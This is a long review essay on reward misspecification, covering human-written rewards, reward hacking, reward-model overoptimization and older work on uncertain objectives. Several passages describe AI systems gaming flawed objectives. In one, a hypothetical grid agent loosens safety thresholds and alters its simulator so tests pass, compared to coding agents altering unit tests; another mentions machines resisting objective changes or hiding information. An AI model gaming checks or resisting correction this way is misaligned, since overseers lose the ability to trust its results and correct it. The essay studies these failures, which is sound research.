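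This task had a simple and complete objective that gave 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 for any other step. All the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible as a grade for that situation, but an agent adds up its rewards over time. It can collect about 0.3 per step by staying at the water. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61 percent chance of becoming thirsty on the way ($1 - 0.9^9$), and it then loses a point on nearly every step back, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Booth and colleagues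 found that 83 percent of the participants graded situations this way, while only 30 percent remarked on how rewards accumulate.

The participants had only an hour, and each training run used a random layout, so some of them may never have seen a hard layout. Trying all 12 layouts would have exposed these mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experts write bad objectives at first than that they can't correct them.

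Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. In one case, agents using the same reward averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over their whole training with one algorithm and 107 with another. Thirty more runs reduced the gap but didn't close it. Such differences seem to depend mostly on whether the agent learned the task at all, not on whether it exploited a loophole. Still, engineers who adjust a reward until the behavior looks right may have to start testing again when they change the algorithm. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

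The same habit is common in research on self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate whether the reward favored a car that crashed halfway to its destination over one that stayed parked, and in seven it did.

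Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better. Suppose staying parked is worth 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −90. If $p$ is the probability of success, driving and staying parked score the same when

$$10p - 90(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p = 0.9$. On a 10-kilometer route, a car at this threshold completes nine trips for every crash halfway through a tenth, so it crashes once every 95 kilometers. None of the nine rewards set a stricter standard than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would score as well as a parked one. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

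These results count against the claim that experts write good objectives, but they offer some evidence that objectives can be repaired. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers, and they suspect that this process had already removed them.

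But trial and error tests a reward only on the behavior that agents have learned so far. If crashes carry a heavy penalty, a car that has just begun learning to drive may learn never to move, so a designer who wants it to practice has a reason to keep the penalty low. As the car improves, that penalty becomes too lenient, and the car's behavior may not reveal this. Knox and colleagues suggest deciding on the true penalty at the start, reducing it temporarily, and raising it again as the car learns.

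### The case for repair

Yann LeCun defended the view that flawed objectives can be repaired in time in a public argument with Russell in the fall of 2019. The argument began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. Russell replied with the example of the coffee robot. According to the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun answered that he understood the point but thought it relevant only if people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards.

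LeCun expected designers to make mistakes, as they had with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts, and he wanted a way to change objectives quickly when problems appeared. He argued that societies already do this for people and companies by passing laws, and that it should be much easier with machines because engineers can modify a machine's objectives directly. His main example was Facebook, where he worked. It had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

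Russell replied that Facebook's example supported his argument, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. Facebook had then presumably replaced it with another fixed objective, he said, and the company itself maximizes profit.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take a remedy from economics. When an employer can't specify a worker's task, it can sometimes sell the worker the business, so that the worker gains or loses from everything that affects its value. Similarly, designers could reward a news feed for the company's wider results, including whether users stay and whether press coverage is bad. This would probably catch some failures that counting clicks misses. But the reply about profit also applies here, because a company's results leave out harms it doesn't pay for.

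Facebook is evidence for both sides, since it shows that competent people put bad objectives into powerful systems and that they can replace them. Whether they did so in time is unclear from this example, because that depends on how much harm had already occurred and how much of it was lasting.

The general record, including the boat that went in circles, seems more favorable to LeCun. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they attribute simple agents' safety to a lack of skill. An agent that maintained an energy grid's software by acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a disaster. They argue that a fixed objective about outcomes becomes catastrophic only when the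 agent is very capable.

If that is right, people should expect to see a long series of harmless failures before the harmful ones. They should expect the same harmless failures if LeCun is right, so the record so far is weak evidence about much more capable machines.

### When repair comes too late

A simple calculation helps show what repair depends on. Suppose a flawed objective does harm $h$ per day, people take $d$ days to notice and another $f$ days to fix it. The total harm is

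$$h\,(d + f)$$

LeCun's proposal makes $f$, the time needed to fix an objective, small. If the fix takes two days and the flaw does harm $h$ per day, a flaw that people notice after one day does $3h$ of harm, but one that they notice after three years does about $1{,}100h$. Changing objectives quickly does little good if people find the problem late, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did.

Some harms are also hard to see. Russell pointed out in the exchange that governments can measure and tax pollution, but that putting a cost on changes to what people believe and want is much harder. A system that changed people's beliefs and wants might also make them less likely to object. Human feedback doesn't solve the problem if people can't see what went wrong, as with the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object.

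The calculation also assumes that the harm ends once someone fixes the objective. The comparison with jetliners works because engineers could study each crash and build safer planes. They could not do the same after a disaster that left nobody able to repair the objective, and they would struggle to do so after damage that kept spreading by itself.

Finally, $f$ is small only if the machine allows the change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a machine that can resist to a party with a contract that the other side now regrets. The other side has to offer that party something to give up the old terms, and those terms determine how much. If the machine hides information to protect its reward, $d$ grows as well. LeCun's answer was to build a second machine solely to neutralize the first, because he thought a specialized machine would always beat a general one with similar computing power.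 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, summarized the arguments during the exchange and took Russell to be worried that the defending machine could also have a wrong objective.

Bengio also suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Researchers can't determine by experiment how much risk is acceptable, but they could test whether repair gets harder as machines improve. They could ask designers to write a reward, correct the flaws they find, and train a stronger agent on the corrected version, repeating this many times. The results would support LeCun if serious flaws became rare and stayed rare with stronger agents, and Russell if each stronger agent found new ones.

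For deployed systems, the most useful evidence would be the dates when each flaw began, was noticed and was fixed, and any harm that remained afterwards. Incident reports alone would make repair look quicker than it is, because they leave out flaws that nobody has noticed yet. Investigators would also need to examine a random sample of systems that seem to be working well.

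## When maximizing an incomplete objective does harm

Many incomplete objectives do no harm. A navigation program, for example, ignores almost everything its user cares about, and the user usually arrives safely. But researchers have worked out some conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective leaves people worse off.

### Trading away what the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only $J < L$ of them. They assume the following:

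- The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute, where $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ lists how much there is of each.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor $b_i$ that it can't fall below.
- The robot's objective is continuous, rises with each attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
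- The robot changes the world gradually, through possible states only, and eventually pushes its objective as high as it will go.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose that the floors are zero, and that the designers put only revenue and quality into the objective because the others are harder to measure. If the system raises those two equally and wastes nothing, this happens:

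| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Maximizing the incomplete objective helps at first, because revenue is scarce and a small cut in diversity allows about seven times as much of it. After the midpoint, each further gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity lost to get it, but the objective keeps rising.

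Theorem 1 explains the zeros. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The result isn't always disastrous, and here the designers end up only 1.9 worse off than they started.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which unlimited loss is guaranteed. For every $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a compact set (here, one that is closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually reduce the person's utility to that level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is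 also necessary, so the guarantee fails without compactness.

This needs a different example from the recommender, whose constraint uses squares. The square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so that constraint doesn't rise with every attribute once attributes can be negative. Suppose instead that a factory's output $x$ and a river's cleanliness $y$ can add up to at most 10, that either can be negative, and that utility is $-2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$. The less there is of either, the more utility falls when another unit is lost. Utility is about −0.06 at $(5, 5)$, about −1 at $(10, 0)$, and about −1,024 at $(20, -10)$. But if utility were $x + y$, the factory could trade cleanliness for output forever and utility would stay at 10. The objective "maximize output" is equally incomplete in both cases, but it does harm only in the first.

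Real losses usually have a limit. A river, for example, can only get so dirty. In practice, what matters is how bad things are at that limit, and for some attributes, such as the number of people alive, the limit is human extinction.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes avoid the loss. One is to stop the robot from affecting anything its objective omits, so that its objective rises only when utility does. In the recommender example, however, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so a system that had to keep both at 7 could not improve on the starting point.

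The other is to update the objective. At each update, the designers include the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. At the start these are revenue and quality. At $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ all four attributes add the same utility for the resources they use, so the designers should stop the system there. This works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. If it may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

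Combining the two changes works even better. The designers could first let the system trade diversity for revenue while holding everything else fixed, which gives $(5, 1, 5, 7)$ and a utility of 18. They could then let it trade well-being for quality, which raises utility to 20, the maximum. In general, repeating such trades leads to the best state if utility is concave, the constraint is convex and both are smooth.

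So the model supports Russell's claim that a fixed objective can become harmful through optimization alone, and LeCun's claim that people can prevent this by changing the objective. It doesn't show whether they will. To succeed, the designers have to know how much they care about diversity at each point, even though they left it out of the objective because they couldn't measure it, and the system has to let them make the change.

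### How much a designer would have to say

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's wishes a very capable agent would need to be safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes, such as whether someone has cured cancer, rather than the actions that lead to them. Such objectives are attractive because they can reward a machine for finding a method that nobody knows. An agent trained to imitate people has an objective that scores actions instead.

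Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the world or people's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best expected result of competently pursuing a goal chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They consider cases where $\bar V$ is much lower than $V_0$, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

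With true rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that an agent that fully optimizes a proxy $\hat r$ can avoid catastrophe only if

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, q\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $q$ is $\bar V$ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under the random goal. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here between coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $q$. $p$ is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring a given outcome about. The factor $1/p$ arises because the agent will probably be unable to reach a single good outcome that the designer names, so the designer has to supply about $1/p$ alternatives.

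In their energy-grid example, a coding agent is scored on keeping outages low and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, much as coding agents have recently altered unit tests. The designers could forbid both changes after discovering them, but the theorem concerns all the harmful changes they haven't thought to forbid.

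The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, about as much as a short novel in plain text. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount because they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, so a designer would have to rule out a blackout at noon and one at 12:01 separately. A second version lets similar outcomes share a reward, but different groups of outcomes must still be independent. People's preferences seem much more regular than that, which is partly why short instructions to a colleague usually work. The theorem further assumes that the designer supplies the whole objective before the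 agent learns about the world. The two-word instruction "Do nothing" would keep the grid at its current value, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it is about actions. The result is therefore a good reason to avoid one kind of design, but not much evidence about how many bits a real designer would need.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited capability can be both safe and useful, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximize

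$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $P_0$ spreads its choices evenly over the best uninformed policies, and $\lambda$ determines how hard the agent optimizes. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some $\lambda$ above zero give a better expected result than $V_0$, as long as some of those uninformed policies have a chance of turning out better than others. The theorem doesn't tell a designer how to find that $\lambda$, and the improvement could be tiny.

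### Rewarding the means

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook them more often, when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

Their model shows how much damage such a mistake can do. An agent waits in a common state, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches an intermediate state with a reward of $-1$, where it can stay or move on to a goal with a reward of $M$. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, an agent that always moves on receives an average reward of 0.97 per time step.

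Suppose the objective gives some credit for progress and scores the intermediate step as +5 instead of −1. Moving on scores an average of 1.03, while staying at the intermediate step forever scores 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is always −1, the worst possible average. Any score above about 0.99 for the intermediate step would have the same effect, so an error of 2 points is enough to cause this failure even though the main reward is 100.

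They prove that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion between how rewarding a state is and how promising it is, if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. Outside the model, they expect trouble where an agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily linger in the unrewarding states that lead to them. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a reward learned from people climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. The targets in OpenAI's boat race were also a means of getting boats around the course.

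Russell proposes that machines learn what people want from their behavior. This is difficult because much of what people do is a means to something else. If people choose between single steps according to where the steps lead, a standard method of learning rewards from choices recovers only how promising each state is, not which states they want for their own sake. More data doesn't fix this. The machine needs a model of people that allows them to choose things they dislike, such as vegetables, as a means to something else.

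### Proxies that are safe to optimize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) consider a very strict standard of safety, under which a proxy is *unhackable* if no policy change that raises the proxy score lowers the true score.

Suppose someone values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but asks a robot to clean only the attic and bedroom. If the robot can't clean a room partway, this request is unhackable. A request that mentions only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic satisfies it better than cleaning the other two rooms, which the person would value more.

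Even the two-room request fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the request, and one that cleans only the kitchen scores 0. But the person values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rates every policy as equally good.

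The theorem does not show that optimizing a hackable proxy always does harm. A robot that fully optimizes the two-room request cleans two rooms, and the person is better off. A proxy counts as hackable if even one policy scores higher on it than another policy but is worse by the true objective, whether or not training would ever lead from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is conservative, and suggest studying when hackable proxies are safe with high probability or under limited optimization.

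*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies. Average speed seems like a good measure of traffic flow because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. The paper therefore requires only that the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ have a positive correlation $r$ in the situations that some *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, leads to. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

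Write $\Delta$ for a policy's improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations. They prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the situations the new policy visits differ from those the base policy visits. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the proxy score has improved by 0.8. If $\chi^2 = 1$, the true result has improved by at least 0.25. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is −0.5, so the true result may have become worse. A designer can therefore trust an imperfect proxy as long as the agent doesn't go far from familiar situations to improve its score.

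Correlation between a learned reward and the true objective isn't enough alone to prevent harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of what makes an answer acceptable and a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the training data. In one example, training on a reward that seemed predictive lowers the share of acceptable answers.

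### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether more capable agents do more harm with a flawed objective. They wrote nine flawed objectives for four simulated environments, covering road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each objective, and in some cases also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

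Five of the nine objectives lowered true reward, and in four of those cases the agent's behavior changed abruptly as the networks grew. In one, an agent controlled a car joining a highway and had to maximize average speed instead of minimizing commute times. Small networks merged the car into traffic, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which let highway traffic move faster but left the car's passengers stuck.

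The abrupt changes are more worrying because engineers who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. In most cases, checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have revealed the problem, because it was positive. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors that compared each agent with a trusted one, but every detector did poorly on at least one task. However, four of the nine flawed objectives did no such harm at any size they tried.

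The results also depend on which objective the researchers call true. In an insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost to a poorer patient as the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed these roles in a version of the same task, so giving more insulin to keep a patient healthier, which was a failure in the first paper, became the aim.

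Laidlaw and colleagues showed that agents could optimize such proxies with much less danger. They trained agents with and without a penalty for visiting situations that the base policy rarely visits. The table gives the true reward in each case (higher is better), with traffic and insulin scores in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
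| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty has to apply to situations, not just actions. A small change in behavior, such as giving slightly less insulin at each step, can take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing actions alone did not clearly improve on the base policy in the insulin and epidemic tasks.

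These scores somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real designer can't see. The penalty also limited the agent's performance in the epidemic task, where it got only a small part of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. And the method needs a tolerable base policy, which may not exist for a task that nobody has done before.

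### Overoptimizing a reward model

Developers of language models can't ask people to judge every answer during training, so they often train a second network, called a *reward model*, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. *Overoptimization* means raising that score past the point where the answers start to get worse.

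Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized for each proxy's score and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

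They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and original models, these curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

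Here $\alpha$ measures the early gains, and $\beta$ measures how quickly overoptimization sets in. For the best-of-$n$ curve, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The gold score peaks at $d = 2$, which means choosing the best of about 148 answers, and by $d = 4$ the entire gain is gone. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

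Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A larger language model didn't make it worse, whereas larger agents did in Pan and colleagues' simulators. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

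Their formula also gives some support to repairing objectives during optimization. If developers split the optimization into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one, the final gold score should be $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances from each round sum to $d$, and it can't hold for unlimited $k$.

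Developers can also train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

The 2022 experiments left open how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simplified model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons between answers and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain can't exceed

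$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. No cleverer use of the same comparisons can beat this limit. Developers should therefore let $K$ grow roughly in line with $\log(pM)$. With a smaller $K$ they waste some of their data, and with a larger one they risk overoptimization.

Logarithms grow slowly, so more data helps little. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only 37 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score they could reach grew about as slowly as the theory predicts, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well as one in $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the slow growth is better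 established than its exact form.

Aouad and colleagues' theory bounds how much people can gain, but not how bad overoptimization can get. It assumes bell curves, which make extremely bad answers very rare, whereas Marklund and colleagues assume that almost everything a capable agent might bring about is bad. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on whether the system is choosing between draft answers or running a power grid.

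These experiments use a gold model, a large network, in place of people and treat its choices as correct by definition, so they measure only how badly a proxy learns from those choices. They can't detect mistakes people make themselves, as they did with the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object.

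## Uncertain objectives in control theory, decision analysis and operations research

Gao and colleagues could measure overoptimization because they had a gold model that supplied the true score. Outside such experiments, decision-makers usually have to act without knowing the true objective. Russell calls uncertainty about objectives "a surprisingly understudied topic." He writes that AI researchers in the 1980s accepted that a machine could be unsure about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but still assumed that it knew its objective perfectly.

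Outside AI, control engineers, economists and decision analysts had been working on unknown objectives since at least the early 1960s, and some of what Russell proposes would have been familiar to them.

### Working backwards from behavior

A control engineer normally starts with a cost function and calculates the best controller for it. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the inverse problem of finding every cost function for which a given controller is optimal. He analyzed it for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic cost functions.

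Heating a room is a simple case. Let $x_t$ be how far the temperature is from its target, and suppose it changes only when the heating or cooling runs, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. The controller sets $u_t = -k x_t$, which removes a fraction $k$ of the error at each step. If the cost is the sum of $q x_t^2 + r u_t^2$ over time, with positive weights, the controller is optimal exactly when

$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{k^2}{1-k}$$

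A controller that removes half the error at each step is therefore optimal when $q/r = 0.5$, which holds for $q = 1$ and $r = 2$ as well as for $q = 10$ and $r = 20$. A controller with $k = 1.2$ overshoots the target at every step but eventually settles. The formula gives it a negative ratio, so no cost of this form makes it optimal.

Whether this test identifies a bad controller depends on which costs the engineer is willing to consider. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear controller of this kind is optimal for some quadratic cost, if the cost may include the product of $x$ and $u$. For example, the overshooting controller is optimal for the cost $(u + 1.2x)^2$, which is zero when $u = -1.2x$, the controller's own rule, and positive otherwise.

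Engineers in the 1960s also applied the inverse problem to people. They assumed that someone steering a machine by hand was minimizing a cost, and tried to calculate that cost. They faced a difficulty that later arose in inverse reinforcement learning too. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, many reward functions are generally consistent with what a person does. A machine therefore needs some prior idea of what people might want before it can learn much by watching them.

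Operations researchers call their version inverse optimization. In 2001, Ravindra Ahuja and James Orlin studied a general form of it, in which an analyst starts with estimated costs and changes them as little as possible to make an observed choice optimal. For example, a navigation program estimates 20 minutes for the highway and 23 for the back road, but a driver takes the back road. The analyst has to shift the costs by 3 minutes in total, and can add them to the highway or take them off the back road. The analyst can't tell from this choice whether the driver hates highways or likes the scenery. Inverse optimization still produces one set of corrected costs, whereas Russell's machine would retain both explanations and might ask the driver which is right.

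In adaptive control, a controller learns while it runs, but engineers usually had it learn about the *plant*, meaning the thing it controls, and gave it a fixed cost function. One reason is that a plant produces data. If a heater is weaker than expected, the engineer can see this in the temperature readings, but no sensor measures how much the occupants mind being cold compared with paying for heat. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point about reinforcement learning. A machine can learn the effects of actions by observation, and these are often much the same for every user, but rewards vary from user to user and can seldom be observed. Controllers also had less need to learn the cost function while the engineer who chose its weights was around to change them.

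### What a question is worth

Decision analysts help people make difficult choices. Each client wants something different, so analysts cannot take the objective as given. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* became a standard account of how to express a client's preferences as a utility function. A common way to find the function's values is the *standard gamble*. The analyst asks a patient to imagine a drug that cures their condition with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a painless death. If taking the drug and refusing it seem equally good to the patient at $p = 0.8$, living with the condition has a utility of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

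People find such questions hard. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reports that different methods of asking produce very different results for the same person, and that many people give inconsistent answers even after training. Analysts therefore also use *sensitivity analysis*, in which they vary the uncertain numbers to see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, they don't need to ask the person about those numbers.

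Consider a doctor who has to choose between treatments A and B. Half of all patients mainly want to live longer, and the other half mainly want to stay independent.

| Doctor's choice | Wants a longer life (0.5) | Wants independence (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Treatment B | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 | 8 | 9 |

A doctor who chooses without asking should pick A, which is worth 6. Asking first yields 9, so the question is worth 3, and the doctor should ask it unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain.

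Sensitivity analysis shows how much this depends on the 50 percent estimate. If $p$ is the probability that the patient wants a longer life, A is worth $2 + 8p$ and B is worth $8 - 5p$. Without asking the patient, A is the better choice when $p$ is above $6/13$, or about 0.46, and B is better when it is below, so a small error in the doctor's estimate could reverse the choice. At $p = 0.9$, A is clearly better and the question is worth only 0.6. Unreliable answers also reduce the question's value, to 1.7 if $p$ is 0.5 and a fifth of patients misreport what they want.

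The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of patient have utilities on the same scale. Multiplying the second column by ten would not change any choice made by patients who want independence, even among gambles, but it would make B the better blind choice, at 41.5 against 15. Analysts often set a common scale by giving every patient's best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. This lets them compute the averages, but it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. An assistance game also needs an assumption of this kind, because its robot averages over the different things a person might want.

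### Keeping options open

Asking people what they want doesn't help if they don't know yet or will later think differently. It may then be sensible to avoid commitments. The economist Tjalling Koopmans explored this idea in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). In the proceedings of a Vatican conference, *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described the paper as an attempt to formalize why someone would want flexibility now about what to prefer later.

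Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, made this precise. A person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. If she already knows her tastes, a menu is worth exactly as much to her as its best item. But she may strictly prefer a menu with both treatments to a menu with either one alone. Kreps proved that, if her preferences between menus meet certain conditions, she acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and valued a menu $M$ at

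$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{x \in M} U(x, s)$$

where $s$ runs over the tastes she might turn out to have. If $U$ is each number in the treatment table multiplied by its probability, the menu with only A is worth 6, the menu with only B is worth 5.5, and the menu with both is worth 9. The extra 3 is what the doctor's question was worth. Her choices between menus can't separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters, though, since a taste that is twice as likely and matters half as much leads to the same choices. The problem of scale is therefore still there.

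In control theory, Hans Witsenhausen of Bell Laboratories made much the same complaint as Russell, 48 years before him. Witsenhausen (1974) writes in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences* that uncertainty about future preferences "seems to have been largely ignored." He points out that Americans judged energy policy by different standards in 1973 than in 1953, because they gave more weight to the environment. Planners in 1953 could not have predicted exactly how opinion would change, but they could have allowed for the possibility that it would.

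Witsenhausen thought that planners probably treat their current preferences as permanent, then do the same with their new preferences at the next review. This saves them from predicting how opinion will change, but it can lead to commitments that are expensive to reverse. Suppose one power plant is worth 10 by today's standards and another is worth 8. There is a 40 percent chance that opinion will turn against the first plant. It would then be worth −5, while the owners could convert the second so that it is worth 7. Planners who assume that opinion is permanent build the first plant, although its average value by the standards people end up with is 4, compared with 7.6 for the second.

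Witsenhausen uses the term "hindsight criterion" for judging a plan by the preferences people have at the end. The criterion makes sense if people grow wiser with experience, an assumption he considers optimistic. Russell raises the same problem for assistance games when he asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. He also warns that the machine might gradually change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, a danger Witsenhausen doesn't discuss.

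The organization theorist James March generalized the complaint in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978). He observes that a rational choice requires a guess about its consequences and a guess about what the chooser will want when they occur. Two decades of research had already changed how theorists treated the first guess, but behavioral studies had only recently turned to the second.

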